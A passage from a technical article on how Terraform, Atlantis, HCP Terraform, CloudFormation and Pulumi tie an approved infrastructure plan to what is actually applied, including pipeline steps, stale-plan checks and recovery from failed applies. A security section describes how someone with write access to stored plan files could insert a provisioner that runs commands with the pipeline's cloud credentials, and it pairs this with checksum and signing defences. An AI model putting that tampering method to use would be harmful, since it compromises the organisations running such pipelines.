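4. The initial plan for the record had 203.0.113.10 as a known value, so Terraform stops and blames the record's provider.

The engineer now has a larger server, a DNS record that points to the wrong address, and an error message about the wrong resource. The same thing may have happened to ralvarezmar. Someone replying in that thread suggested that the Azure provider could have returned an unexpected value, which Terraform tolerated, and that the error then appeared for the file, whose provider uses newer tools. They said this was unproven and asked for full logs to check.

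Developers can remove part of the exemption for a given resource type with two settings in the old kit, `EnableLegacyTypeSystemPlanErrors` and `EnableLegacyTypeSystemApplyErrors`, which turn the logged warnings into errors. HashiCorp recommends turning both on for testing and leaving one off only if it causes errors the developer can't avoid. A team that relies heavily on one resource type could check its provider's source code for these settings, or run a test apply with `TF_LOG=TRACE` and search the log for "tolerating".

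### Data read only during apply

Terraform normally looks up data sources while planning, so the plan contains the real values. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform postpones a lookup until the apply if it depends on something Terraform can't know yet, or on a resource that the plan will change. (In version 0.12 and earlier, adding `depends_on` to a data source always postponed the lookup.) The readable plan marks a postponed lookup with `<=` and the words "will be read during apply".

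A value that is unknown until apply can make a plan list more changes than the apply makes. In HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, a data source has a `depends_on` setting that refers to a resource with a pending change. Another resource uses the data, so its new value is unknown and the plan lists two resources to change. During the apply, the lookup returns the same data as before, so the second resource needs no update. Terraform reports one resource changed, and that change was in the approved plan.

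A postponed lookup can also change what an approver has agreed to. Suppose the engineer doesn't write `ami-2222` in the configuration but tells Terraform to look up the newest image:

```
data "aws_ami" "web" {
  most_recent = true
  depends_on  = [aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.https]
  # ...
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami = data.aws_ami.web.id
  # ...
}
```

If the plan doesn't change the firewall rule, Terraform looks up the image at 10:00 and the plan contains `ami-2222`. If somebody publishes `ami-3333` at 10:30, the new server still uses `ami-2222`. But if the same plan also changes the firewall rule, Terraform delays the lookup until the apply at 11:05 and gets `ami-3333`. The colleague has approved a server whose image is "known after apply". Terraform reports no error, because an unknown value may become any text.

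In this example, Terraform would replace the server even if the lookup found the old image, `ami-1111`. Terraform can drop an unnecessary update during apply, but by default it starts a replacement by deleting the old server, before the provider makes the final plan for the new one.

HashiCorp recommends removing `depends_on` from data sources wherever possible and letting Terraform infer dependencies from the expressions. A team can also restrict the lookup, as in HashiCorp's example, which accepts only images that belong to the company and have the tag `Tested`. The colleague would then approve "the newest tested image", which may be good enough for a web server. For anything more sensitive, the engineer can write the image's identifier in the configuration.

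### Scripts run by provisioners

A *provisioner* is a block in the configuration that copies files or runs commands when Terraform creates or destroys an object. The commands can run on the new server or on the machine where Terraform runs. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* tells users to try every alternative first, because Terraform "cannot predictably model" what a provisioner does.

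This is the largest gap in the plan for an approver. If the website's server has a provisioner that runs `configure.sh`, the readable plan shows that the server will be replaced but leaves out the script. The script could install the website, delete a database or call Amazon's API to change the firewall, and the plan would look the same. The initial and final plans compare the server's attributes, which don't include the script's effects. The colleague has to find the provisioner in the configuration, read the script and work out what it does.

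The files and scripts that a provisioner uses can change between review and apply. The plan file contains a copy of the provisioner block, including any commands written directly in it. But a provisioner that uploads a file refers to it by path, as in `source = "conf/myapp.conf"`. The plan doesn't include the file itself, so Terraform uploads whatever is at that path during the apply. Scripts that a command calls can change in the same way.

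Provisioners also weaken the record of what happened. Terraform 1.4.7 hides all of a provisioner's output if the provisioner's configuration contains a sensitive value. By default, a provisioner connecting over SSH doesn't check the server's identity, because a new server's key isn't known in advance.

If a script fails after Terraform creates an object, Terraform marks the object as tainted because it cannot determine how much of the script's work was done. With the setting `on_failure = continue`, Terraform ignores the failure, so an apply can succeed even if the script failed to install the website on a new web server.

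Scripts can also run before a deletion. If one fails, Terraform runs it again at the next apply, so it has to be safe to run more than once. Terraform skips the script if the object is tainted or uses `create_before_destroy`, or if the engineer has removed the whole resource block, which contains the script's instructions. Reviewers can easily miss these conditions, and should check all three before approving the deletion of a database that they assume a script will back up first.

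### Ephemeral values

Ephemeral values, which Terraform leaves out of the plan file, may differ between the plan and the apply. A short-lived credential issued at 10:00, for example, may have expired by 11:05. In 2024, when the feature was still experimental, HashiCorp's main example was an input variable for credentials "that must change between plan and apply".

Terraform doesn't store the value used for planning, so it can't compare that value with the one supplied during apply. It will use whatever the pipeline supplies.

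The damage this can do is limited because Terraform accepts ephemeral values only where it doesn't need to store them. The engineer can't use one to set the server's image, for instance, because the plan and the state have to include the image. But provisioners and their connection settings accept ephemeral values, so one could determine the password for a server or, in principle, which server a script connects to. A team that passes its Amazon credentials this way has to control who can supply them because, as with environment variables, the approved plan doesn't fix the account.

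### Function results and local files

Terraform evaluates the configuration again during the apply, and that includes calling its functions again. If a function returns something different the second time, the final plan may no longer match the initial one. Functions that providers supply are supposed to return the same result whenever they get the same arguments, and Terraform checks that they do. In HashiCorp's code for version 1.12.2, the check works like this:

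1. During planning, Terraform calls the function and computes two SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the input differs. One covers the provider, the function's name and the arguments. The other covers the result.
2. It saves both hashes in the plan file.
3. During the apply, it calls the function again and uses the hash of the call to find the saved hash of the result.
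4. If the new result has a different hash, it stops with an error.

Saving hashes instead of results keeps the plan file small, since a result can be very large. But Terraform then can't display the old result during the apply, only report that the new one is inconsistent. The check also covers only calls that Terraform made during planning. If an argument was unknown at 10:00, the plan normally contains no hash for the call, and Terraform has nothing to compare the result with.

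In 1.12.2 this check covered provider functions but not Terraform's own functions for reading files, although a file can easily change between plan and apply. If the file supplied a known value, the comparison of the two plans caught the change. The thread *Provider produced inconsistent final plan on aws_lambda_function {source_code_hash}* describes a plan, made with version 0.15.0, that contained the hash of a local zip file. The plan succeeded, but the apply failed with the error in the thread's title. *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes* describes a generated file that listed a company's machines and changed when the user removed one.

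Other changes to files were harder to trace. A configuration can use `fileexists` to decide whether to create a server, and if the file is created or deleted partway through the run, the configuration no longer matches the plan. According to a reply in HashiCorp's forum, many users had reported crashes and other confusing failures of this sort. Terraform had always depended on files staying the same but had no way to enforce this.

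Version 1.13.0, released on 20 August 2025, extended the check to file functions (HashiCorp, 2025). Some configurations that had worked for years then failed. In *Fileexists returns an inconsistent result*, wollo77 reported that after an upgrade from 1.8.5 to 1.13.1, `fileexists("./jslogpush.zip")` caused an error during the apply. wollo77 couldn't see what Terraform was comparing the function's result with, since the state didn't contain it. A reply suggested that the zip file probably didn't exist during planning and that something created it before or during the apply. Another user had the same problem with the `file` function after upgrading from 1.12.2.

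File functions are meant for files that come with the configuration, not for files that Terraform creates during a run. In *`filebase64sha256` Function Running At Wrong Time*, afrazo tried to hash a zip file that Terraform was supposed to build first. Adding `depends_on` didn't help, because the function ran before the file existed. A team can avoid most of these errors if its pipeline builds any zip files before the plan, and runs plan and apply from identical copies of the configuration directory.

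Suppose the website server's start-up script comes from `file("setup.sh")` and somebody edits `setup.sh` at 10:30. Both before and after version 1.13, Terraform should refuse to create a server with the edited script. But it will probably have deleted the old server by then, because it evaluates the new server's settings only when it is about to create it. The colleague's approval isn't used to deploy the edited script, but the website is offline until somebody makes a new plan.

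HashiCorp relaxed the check in two ways in version 1.13.5, released on 5 November 2025. The first change fixed a bug with `templatefile`, which fills in a text template from a file. A template can call functions whose results are expected to vary, such as the current time, and Terraform had wrongly treated the different text as an error. The second change lets file functions return different results inside a provider's settings.

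The changelog doesn't say why provider settings are exempt, but credentials are a plausible reason. A pipeline may read a short-lived token from a file, and the token it reads at 11:05 will rarely be the one it read at 10:00. The exemption lets such pipelines work again. It also means the function check won't stop the apply if somebody replaces the token with one for a different Amazon account.

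## Carrying an approval through a pipeline, and handling rejected or half-finished applies

Terraform starts its checks when it receives a plan file. Before that, the pipeline has to carry the right file from the machine that made it to the machine that applies it, usually with a person's approval in between. The team also needs a routine for when Terraform rejects the file or stops partway through the changes.

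In the website example, the pipeline again follows the slower timetable. It makes the plan at 10:00, the colleague approves it at 14:00, and the pipeline applies it at 15:00. Many build systems start a fresh machine for each job, so the machine that applies the plan starts without the files from the job that made the plan.

### From plan to apply, step by step

HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* lists four basic steps: initialize the working directory, make the plan, have a person review it, and apply it. With storage, policy checks and a record of the approval added, the website's pipeline works like this:

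1. The planning machine downloads the configuration, installs the providers and saves the plan.
2. From that saved file, it produces readable text for the colleague and JSON for the policy check.
3. It packs the whole working directory into an archive, computes the archive's checksum and stores both.
4. A policy program tests the JSON. If a rule fails, the pipeline stops before anyone spends time on a review.
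5. The colleague reads the text and approves. The pipeline records who approved, when, and the archive's checksum.
6. The applying machine fetches the archive, compares its checksum with the one in the approval, unpacks it and applies the plan.

```
# Planning machine, 10:00
cd /work/website
terraform init -input=false
terraform plan -input=false -out=tfplan
terraform show -no-color tfplan > /review/plan.txt
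terraform show -json tfplan > /review/plan.json
tar -czf /store/website.tgz -C /work website
sha256sum /store/website.tgz

# Applying machine, 15:00
cp /store/website.tgz /tmp/
sha256sum /tmp/website.tgz        # must match the approval
tar -xzf /tmp/website.tgz -C /work
cd /work/website
terraform apply -input=false tfplan
```

The `-input=false` flag stops Terraform from waiting for input when nobody is there to provide it. The applying machine copies the archive, then checks and unpacks the copy. Using the stored archive directly would leave another time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap, because somebody could replace it between the check and the unpacking.

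HashiCorp recommends archiving the whole directory, not just `tfplan`, because the apply may need other files, including the provider plugins that `terraform init` puts in the `.terraform` subdirectory and local files such as `setup.sh`. HashiCorp's procedure doesn't include the checksums.

### Conditions on the second machine

The applying machine has to match the planning machine in several ways, according to HashiCorp:

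- The directory must have the same absolute path, because a plan can contain absolute paths to modules and other files. Most teams arrange this by running both jobs in containers.
- The operating system and processor type must be the same. An engineer can't make a plan on a Windows laptop and apply it on a Linux server.
- Terraform and the provider plugins must be identical.
- The credentials must belong to the same account. Terraform can't check this, and it is an easy mistake to make if the team plans with read-only credentials and applies with others.

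Since version 1.1, `terraform apply` returns an error if any file in a provider's package has changed since the plan. Earlier versions compared only each plugin's main executable, according to HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v1.1*. One aim of the change, according to a copy of HashiCorp's release notes for the 1.1.0 beta, was to give more assurance that nobody had modified the plugins "inadvertently or maliciously" between plan and apply.

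### Connecting the approval to one plan

The pipeline also has to identify which plan the colleague approved. If the engineer makes a second plan at noon, Terraform would accept either one at 15:00. HashiCorp suggests either allowing only one outstanding plan at a time or having the approval step pass on enough information to identify the right plan. The checksum in the approval record provides that information.

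HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan, because applying one normally makes the others stale. Approving or dismissing each plan before creating the next saves people from reviewing plans that can never run. But if the website's plan waits five hours for the colleague, every other change to that workspace has to wait too.

Many teams also run `terraform plan` on each pull request to help with code review. HashiCorp advises against saving these plans, because the pipeline should make a new one from the main branch after the merge. A reviewer who approves the pull request is therefore approving the configuration and an earlier prediction of its effects, so the plan made after the merge needs its own approval.

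### Secrets in the stored file

A plan file holds the configuration, variables and state, including any secrets in them, in readable form. Marking a variable as sensitive only stops Terraform from printing it. Scalr, which sells a service for running Terraform, notes in *Secrets in Terraform state* that a plan saved with `-out` still contains the value in plaintext.

The saved plan's copy of the state covers the whole workspace, not only the resources the plan changes. If the company managed a customer database in the same workspace as the website, a plan that changed one DNS record could contain the database's password. Anyone who could download build artifacts, which in many companies means every engineer, could unzip the plan file and read the password.

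HashiCorp's tutorial warns against ever committing a plan file to version control, in binary or JSON form. The pipeline should keep the file in an encrypted store that few people can read, and delete it soon after the apply. For an audit trail, the company can instead keep the plan's readable text, the file's checksum and the approval record.

### Why write access is the power to change the plan

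Terraform doesn't sign the plan file. HashiCorp's 1.4.7 code writes no signature to the archive for a later command to verify. The zip format stores a checksum for each entry, but the checksum only detects accidental damage, because anyone who edits an entry can recompute it.

Suppose an attacker can write to the store but has no access to Amazon. At 14:30, after the approval, they open `tfplan` and add a provisioner to the web server's block in the copied configuration:

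```
provisioner "local-exec" {
  command = "..."    # runs on the applying machine
}
```

The attacker doesn't need to edit the change list, the serial or the lineage. At 15:00 the stale-plan check passes, Terraform creates the new server as planned, and then it runs the attacker's command on the applying machine, which has the company's Amazon credentials. Write access to the store therefore lets the attacker do anything the pipeline can do.

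The provider check wouldn't stop this, since the attacker hasn't changed a plugin. Comparing checksums would stop it, as long as the attacker can't also edit the approval record. The planning machine can instead sign the archive with a key that only it can use. The signature shows that the file came from the planning job, but that job also signs plans that nobody has approved, so the approval record still has to identify the file.

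### What a policy check can and can't stop

A policy check has to test the plan that the pipeline will apply. If the checking job runs its own `terraform plan`, it tests a separate plan whose contents may differ. The website's pipeline avoids this by producing the JSON from `tfplan`.

In HCP Terraform, a failed policy can pause or prevent an apply, depending on how strictly the company enforces it. HashiCorp's *The CLI-driven remote run workflow* shows a "soft-mandatory" policy, which an authorised user can overrule by typing `override`. Terraform 1.12.2 will not apply a saved plan that has failed such a policy until someone overrides the failure.

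HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* warns that policy checks on a plan made with `-target` cover only the selected resources, so a rule that requires a change to another resource may fail. A company can write a policy that forbids targeting.

HashiCorp's *Security model* describes policies in HCP Terraform as "a guide or set of guardrails, not a security boundary". They can catch an engineer who forgets to encrypt a disk, but HashiCorp doesn't design them to stop anyone trying to get around them. HCP Terraform gives outside services used for checks, which it calls *run tasks*, access to all of the configuration and plan data, so each one is another place from which secrets can leak.

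### Code that runs before the approval

Terraform can run code while making a plan if the configuration includes an external data source, which runs a program, or a malicious provider. *Security*, a page in the documentation for Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from pull requests, therefore warns that requiring approval for `terraform apply` is not enough if attackers can submit pull requests. Their code could steal the credentials before anyone has seen a plan.

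HCP Terraform has the same weakness. HashiCorp says that permission to plan is equivalent to permission to write for security purposes, because both operations can run arbitrary code with access to all the workspace's variables and its state. Keeping the two permissions separate protects against accidents.

A company can reduce the risk by giving the planning machine read-only credentials and restricting which providers it can install. It can also have someone approve the pull request before the pipeline plans it. Read-only credentials don't protect the secrets in the state, because Terraform has to read the state to plan.

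### Saved plans in HCP Terraform

HCP Terraform avoids moving the plan between machines. Since version 1.6.0, `terraform plan -out=tfplan` can make a plan on HashiCorp's servers, where it stays. The local file is only a bookmark that points to it, as HashiCorp's 1.13.3 code shows:

```
{"remote_plan_format":1,"run_id":"run-...","hostname":"app.terraform.io"}
```

HashiCorp's automation guide says users can't apply a saved plan with remote operations. This is out of date for plans made on the server, but users still can't upload a plan made on their own machine.

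| | Pipeline artifact | HCP Terraform saved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the local file | All those in the configuration, variables and state | None |
| Who can read the plan | Anyone who can download the file | Users with permission to read runs; only workspace admins get the JSON |
| What an attacker can do by editing the file | Change the plan | Point to another run |
| After another apply changes the state | Terraform rejects the file at apply | The server discards the plan |
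| If nobody applies it | The file stays valid until the state changes | The server may discard it after a few weeks |

Editing the local file is less dangerous here but still risky. Terraform's 1.12.2 code checks that the run is on the configured server, belongs to the current workspace and is ready for confirmation. If two saved plans for the website are waiting, an attacker could replace one run's identifier in the file with the other's, and Terraform would apply the wrong plan. The pipeline should compare the run's identifier with the one in the approval record.

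The server also refuses to apply a run that somebody has already confirmed or applied, whatever the state's serial is. Local plan files don't record whether they have been applied.

Saved plans skip the workspace's queue while planning, so several can be pending at once. According to HashiCorp's *Remote operations*, a user can apply one only when no other run is in progress. HCP Terraform never applies a saved plan automatically, even in a workspace that automatically applies other successful plans. But running `terraform apply tfplan` counts as confirmation, so a pipeline with the right permissions can still apply a plan that nobody has read.

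### Atlantis: approval through a pull request

Atlantis is a server that runs Terraform in response to comments on pull requests. When the engineer opens a pull request with the new image, Atlantis plans the change and posts the result as a comment. The colleague approves the pull request, and somebody comments `atlantis apply`. Atlantis then runs `terraform apply` on the stored plan file.

By default, Atlantis keeps plan files on its server's disk. If the disk fails, applying produces an error and the team has to plan again, which is inconvenient but safe.

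Atlantis holds a lock for much longer than Terraform does. According to *Locking* in the Atlantis documentation, Atlantis locks the directory and workspace from the plan until somebody merges or closes the pull request or discards the plan. Anyone who tries to plan the same workspace from another pull request gets an error with a link to the one holding the lock. This enforces HashiCorp's advice to have one outstanding plan at a time, but only for changes that go through Atlantis.

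The long lock also lets the team apply before merging. If the DNS update fails, the engineer can fix the problem in the same pull request and try again. If the team merged first, every failed apply would need a new pull request.

The approval is less closely tied to the plan, because it applies to the pull request rather than to a plan file. Atlantis' *Apply Requirements* describes a setting that requires at least one person other than the author to approve the pull request. If somebody comments `atlantis plan -- -destroy` after the colleague approves, Atlantis replaces the stored plan with one that deletes the whole website. The code hasn't changed, so the pull request is still approved. An older edition of the same page says that anyone who can comment on the pull request can run the apply once the requirements are met.

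Without arguments, `atlantis apply` applies every unapplied plan in the pull request, including any that someone created manually for another workspace. A team that wants its approval to cover one plan should name the workspace in the command and dismiss the approval whenever Atlantis makes a new plan.

Teams adjust these settings. The example in GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* requires an approved and mergeable pull request, turns on policy checks, and takes the lock when applying instead of when planning. Several pull requests can then have plans for the same workspace, so Terraform's stale-plan check has to reject the outdated ones.

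### After a stale-plan rejection

Suppose a colleague creates a monitoring alarm in the website's workspace at noon, and Terraform rejects the approved plan at 15:00. The engineer should:

1. Update the branch with the latest configuration from the main branch.
2. Make a new plan with the same options, variables and versions as before.
3. Run the policy checks on the new plan.
4. Compare its changes with the approved ones.
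5. Either carry the approval over to the new file or ask the colleague again, and record the new checksum in both cases.

The first step is easy to forget. The alarm is now in the state, but the engineer's old branch has no block for it, so a plan made from that branch would propose deleting the alarm. The plan would pass the stale-plan check because it was made against the latest state. Atlantis has an optional "undiverged" requirement, which blocks an apply if the branch lacks recent changes from the main branch.

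The pipeline should keep the JSON version from 10:00 for the comparison, because `terraform show` can't open the old plan file if somebody has upgraded Terraform since then.

The comparison works like the one for a second plan made just before the apply. The script can ignore the entry for the new alarm, which the new plan doesn't change. It should also compare changes to outputs, the values a configuration makes available to other programs.

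### Whether the old approval may stand

What the colleague did at noon determines whether the engineer needs a new approval:

| Apply at noon | The website's new plan | Old approval |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the mail server's DNS record | Same changes as before | Can stand |
| Creates an alarm that refers to the web server's identifier | Also updates the alarm, because the identifier will change | Ask again |
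| Makes the web server larger | Creates a larger server than the colleague approved | Ask again |
| Installs `ami-2222` and updates the DNS record | No changes | Nothing left to approve |

Automatic re-approval is most useful in busy workspaces. With two other applies per eight-hour day, a plan has about a 29% chance of still being valid after a five-hour review. If every rejection leads to another five-hour review, a change needs about 3.5 reviews on average before it is applied. If nine in ten of those applies don't affect the website's plan, and the pipeline automatically re-approves identical changes, the average falls to about 1.1. People who have to approve the same text three times will probably stop reading it, so the extra reviews may add little safety.

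By default, dflook's GitHub action *terraform-apply action* applies the plan that a companion action has added to the pull request, and it fails if that plan is missing or has changed. A team using such a tool should check whether it compares the plan's readable text or its full data, because the text hides sensitive values and unchanged attributes.

But identical changes can have different consequences. The colleague may have approved the replacement at 14:00 because nobody was using the old server. If the apply at noon had put a customer's files on it through a provisioner, the new plan could still list the same changes. Some approvals also depend on timing, since a ten-minute outage may be acceptable on a quiet afternoon but not during a product launch.

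Automatic re-approval also makes the comparison script part of the approval. If the script ignores unknown values or doesn't check for deletions, it can approve a change that no person has seen. The team should review changes to the script as carefully as changes to the infrastructure.

A reasonable rule is to let an approval carry over for a few hours if the changes, the related configuration and the scripts it runs are identical. For a web server that the company can rebuild in minutes, this is probably safer than tiring out the reviewer with repeat requests. Deleting or replacing anything that stores data should need a new approval, because asking again takes one person a few minutes and a lost database may be impossible to recover.

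### When the server changes but the DNS update fails

Now suppose Terraform accepts the plan at 15:00, but the pipeline's credentials lack permission to change DNS records. Terraform deletes the old server, creates the new one and then gets an error from Amazon:

| Object | After the failed apply |
|---|---|
| Old web server | Deleted |
| New web server | Running at 203.0.113.25 and listed in the state |
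| DNS record | Still points to 203.0.113.10 |
| State | Serial 42 or higher |
| `tfplan` | Stale |

Visitors can't reach the site. Terraform doesn't undo the finished changes, as KodeKloud's course notes point out, and it couldn't restore the old server because it has no copy of the disk. If the engineer changed the configuration back to `ami-1111`, Terraform would replace the new server with a third one at another address, and it would still need permission to update the DNS record.

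In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform stores the resulting state even if the apply ended in an error. The next plan can therefore start from what actually happened:

```
  # aws_route53_record.www will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_route53_record" "www" {
      ~ records = [
          - "203.0.113.10",
          + "203.0.113.25",
        ]
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

This plan is better for a reviewer than the original because the new address is now known. The team still has to decide whether the approval from 14:00 covers it. An equality check would fail because the new plan lacks the server's replacement and includes a value that was unknown in the original.

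A looser test is to accept the new plan if each of its changes was in the approved plan, with the same action, the same old values, and the same new values wherever they were known. The pipeline should also check that the formerly unknown address belongs to the new server. With the site down, this rule could save a long wait. A person should look at the new plan if it contains anything else, such as a second replacement because a script failed and Terraform marked the server as tainted.

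*Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* describes a similar recovery with Terraform 1.15.8. After an apply failed partway for lack of permissions, Classmethod's engineer compared Terraform's output, the remote state and queries to Amazon to find out which resources existed. The engineer kept those resources, added only the missing permissions, made a new plan from the remote state and applied it. Giving the pipeline full administrator rights would have been quicker, but every later plan would have had them too.

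Setting `create_before_destroy` would make this failure less harmful. Terraform would create the new server, try to update the DNS record, and delete the old server only after that. When the update failed, the old server should still be running, and visitors would still reach it.

If the machine running the apply crashes, Terraform may also leave the state locked. HashiCorp's *Recover state from backup overview* recommends finding out why the state is locked before using `terraform force-unlock`, because the lock may belong to an apply that is still running.

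### When Terraform can't save the state

Recovery is harder if Terraform changes the infrastructure but can't store the new state, for example because the storage bucket is unavailable. HashiCorp's 1.13.3 code has two fallbacks:

1. Terraform writes the state to a file called `errored.tfstate` in the working directory.
2. If that fails too, it prints the whole state to the terminal as JSON.

If Terraform also fails to print the state, the record of any objects created during the apply is lost, and someone has to find them in AWS and import them one by one.

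Both fallbacks are designed for a person at the keyboard. A pipeline often deletes the machine that ran the apply, along with `errored.tfstate`, as soon as the job ends. The job should copy the file to secure storage even when the apply fails. It also shouldn't retry automatically, because the old plan may still pass the stale-plan check. If Terraform prints the state, every password in it ends up in the build log, so the team has to restrict access to the log and change the passwords.

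Once the bucket is available again, the engineer runs `terraform state push errored.tfstate`. The file keeps the state's lineage and serial, so Terraform can detect whether somebody has stored a newer version. After the upload, the engineer makes a new plan to see which changes remain.

In HCP Terraform, the program that runs the apply uploads `errored.tfstate` to the server, and an administrator can download it through the API. According to HashiCorp's *Recover Terraform State From Failed Apply Run*, this recovery method requires the September 2023 release of Terraform Enterprise or later, and version 1.12.1 or later of HashiCorp's agent if the company uses its own machines. On older versions, the team must import the missing objects by hand.

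### Checking the result with a new plan

After a successful apply, the pipeline should run `terraform plan` again with the same configuration and a full refresh. If the infrastructure matches the configuration, Terraform reports that no changes are needed. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, a script can read the result from the exit code, where 0 means no changes, 1 means an error, and 2 means the plan contains changes.

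For the website, this plan would show a firewall rule that somebody deleted before the apply. It wouldn't show a start-up script that failed silently or a disk image with a broken web server, so the pipeline should also request a page from the site. Any changes in the new plan need their own approval. Applying them automatically would be especially dangerous after a bug like the one in Terraform 1.1.0 and 1.1.1.

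In those versions, Terraform could apply a plan, report success, change nothing and save an empty state. HashiCorp's *Terraform CLI v1.1.2 released* traced this to a failure to build the graph that orders an apply's tasks. Terraform should have stopped with an error. HashiCorp didn't expect the bug to affect configurations that already worked, but a later mistake in one could trigger it. HashiCorp released the fix on 17 December 2021 (*Release v1.1.2*, 2021).

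If this had happened to the website, the colleague would have approved the right plan, the pipeline would have delivered the right file, and the stale-plan check would have passed. But the old server would still be running `ami-1111`, and Terraform would no longer have a record of that server. A pipeline that relied on the reported success would have marked the change as done.

A new plan would have exposed the problem immediately by proposing to create all three objects:

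```
Plan: 3 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

If the pipeline had applied this plan, it could have created a second server and left the first running unmanaged. The right response is to stop and restore the state from a backup. Upgrading prevents the bug from recurring but doesn't restore the lost records. In *Terraform applied no changes and unexpectedly emptied the State File*, HashiCorp advises users who can't upgrade immediately to restore the backup and go back to version 1.0.11.

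The backup's serial, 41, would be lower than the empty state's, so `terraform state push` would reject the backup unless the engineer raised its serial or used `-force`. Once the state was restored, the next plan would again include replacing the web server and updating the DNS record, since Terraform had done neither.

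## How CloudFormation and Pulumi tie a preview to its execution

Terraform rejects an approved plan if the state has changed since the plan was created. CloudFormation, Amazon's service for managing infrastructure from text files, has a similar rule. Pulumi instead recomputes the changes at execution and stops if they go beyond the approved ones.

Suppose the company manages its website with each of these tools in turn. The engineer previews the new disk image at 10:00. At noon another engineer uses the same tool to add a monitoring alarm. At 12:30 an administrator who suspects an attack uses Amazon's web console to restrict the firewall rule to the office's own addresses. The colleague approves the change to the disk image at 14:00, and the pipeline executes it at 15:00.

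### CloudFormation change sets

CloudFormation calls the configuration a *template*. A *stack* is the group of resources that it manages from one template, roughly like a Terraform workspace. A *change set* is a stored list of proposed changes to a stack, and the website's would work like this:

1. At 10:00 the engineer submits the template with `ami-2222`. CloudFormation compares it with the stack's existing template and stores the differences, according to AWS's *CreateChangeSet*. It doesn't change the stack yet.
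2. The colleague reads the list. As AWS's *DescribeChangeSet* shows, it gives the action for each resource and whether the resource needs replacing. The property values appear only if the request asks for them.
3. At 15:00 the pipeline executes the change set. CloudFormation updates the stack from the inputs it received at 10:00, according to AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet*, so editing the template file at noon has no effect.

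The change set stays on Amazon's servers, so the pipeline has no file to carry or protect. But it must record the change set's full identifier with the approval, not just its name, because somebody could delete the change set and create another with the same name.

A change set can also specify which identity makes the changes, which a Terraform plan leaves open. The engineer can name a *role*, a set of AWS permissions, for CloudFormation to use during execution. If the engineer doesn't name one, CloudFormation uses the role previously associated with the stack or, if there is none, the user's own permissions.

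The alarm added at noon makes the website's change set unusable, although the alarm has nothing to do with the web server. If the other engineer added it by executing a second change set, CloudFormation deletes the stack's other change sets, and the pipeline gets a "not found" error at 15:00. If the engineer updated the stack directly, the website's change set remains, but its status becomes `OBSOLETE` and CloudFormation won't execute it. Either way, the team has to create a new change set and get it approved. The pipeline should save a copy of each change set for review, so that the team can compare the new one with the original even if CloudFormation has deleted the original.

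A change set also works only once. If the update fails, the team needs to create a new one, according to AWS's *Execute a change set for a CloudFormation stack*. CloudFormation checks for some common causes of failure, such as conflicting names and exceeded quotas, when it creates the change set, but the update can still fail.

### Drift-aware change sets

A standard change set compares templates and doesn't check the real objects, so it doesn't include the administrator's edit to the firewall rule, whether the edit happens before or after 10:00. Because the rule hasn't changed in the template, CloudFormation doesn't update the real one, and the administrator's restriction stays.

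On 18 November 2025, AWS (2025) announced drift-aware change sets, which users select with `--deployment-mode REVERT_DRIFT`. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, CloudFormation compares the new template, the template from the last deployment, and the real configuration of the resources. It reads this configuration when the user creates the change set.

AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* shows why the extra comparison matters. A template gives a small program 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB in the web console. Later, a developer who doesn't know about the edit changes the template to 256 MB. Comparing only the templates shows an increase from 128 MB to 256 MB, but a drift-aware change set shows that the program's memory would drop from 512 MB to 256 MB, which could bring the outage back.

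Executing a drift-aware change set makes every resource in the stack match the template, including those the engineer didn't change. If the administrator had restricted the firewall rule at 9:30, the website's change set would have included reopening it to the public. The colleague could have stopped the change, and the engineer could have added the restriction to the template. CloudFormation would then have left the rule as it was and marked it as no longer drifted.

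The comparison has exceptions:

- For 27 listed resource types, and any others without drift detection, CloudFormation compares only the templates.
- It compares passwords and other write-only values with the last deployment, because it can't read the real ones.
- It leaves alone values that Amazon's services adjust themselves, such as the number of servers in a group that grows with demand, unless the engineer has changed them in the template.
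- It can't undo drift in a property that Amazon doesn't allow anyone to change on an existing object.

The change set lists the drifted properties that CloudFormation will ignore, with reasons, so a reviewer can check them.

Drift-aware change sets can also undo legitimate work. Suppose the company keeps some firewall rules in a separate stack and attaches them to a security group in the website's stack. CloudFormation treats those rules as drift and can remove them, even if somebody approved them in the other stack. To catch this, the colleague would have to recognise that the rule marked for removal belongs to another team.

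In the example, the administrator edits the rule at 12:30, after CloudFormation has read it, so the colleague sees no drift at 14:00. AWS doesn't describe CloudFormation reading the real objects again at execution, or refusing to execute if they have changed. It does say that during execution CloudFormation "will match resource properties with template values". If CloudFormation checks the firewall rule again at 15:00, it could reopen the site to the suspected attacker, which nobody approved. If it makes only the listed changes, the restriction stays. A team that needs to know which happens can try it on a test stack.

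### Pulumi update plans

Pulumi users describe their infrastructure in a program written in a language such as TypeScript. Pulumi runs the program to find out which resources it declares, then compares them with its recorded state. `pulumi preview` shows the resulting changes, and `pulumi up` makes them.

By default, nothing ties the two together. Pulumi's *Announcing the Public Preview of Update Plans* acknowledges that an update can make changes beyond those in the preview if the program or the infrastructure has changed in between. An *update plan* is a saved preview that limits the later update:

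```
pulumi preview --save-plan=plan.json
pulumi up --plan=plan.json
```

The plan is a readable JSON file that lists the expected steps, new property values and options for each resource, along with the stack's configuration settings. It doesn't contain the program or a version number for the recorded state, so at 15:00 Pulumi runs whatever program is on the pipeline's machine and checks each resource against the plan.

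If the engineer changes the image to `ami-3333` at noon and the pipeline uses the edited program, Pulumi stops with an error. Terraform would ignore the edit and build the approved server from `ami-2222`. Neither tool deploys the unapproved image, but Pulumi's error also alerts the team to the edit.

A program can give different results when it runs again, even if nobody has edited it. For example, Pulumi adds random endings to the names of new objects. The plan stores the seed for each ending, so a storage bucket that the reviewer saw as `my-bucket-6209a55` gets the same name during the update.

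### Which deviations cause an error

An update may do less than its plan, but not more. Pulumi's source code for version 3.45 has these rules:

| In the plan | At execution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Update or no change | Allowed |
| Update | No change | Allowed |
| Update | Replace | Error |
| No change | Update | Error |
| A known new value | A different value | Error |
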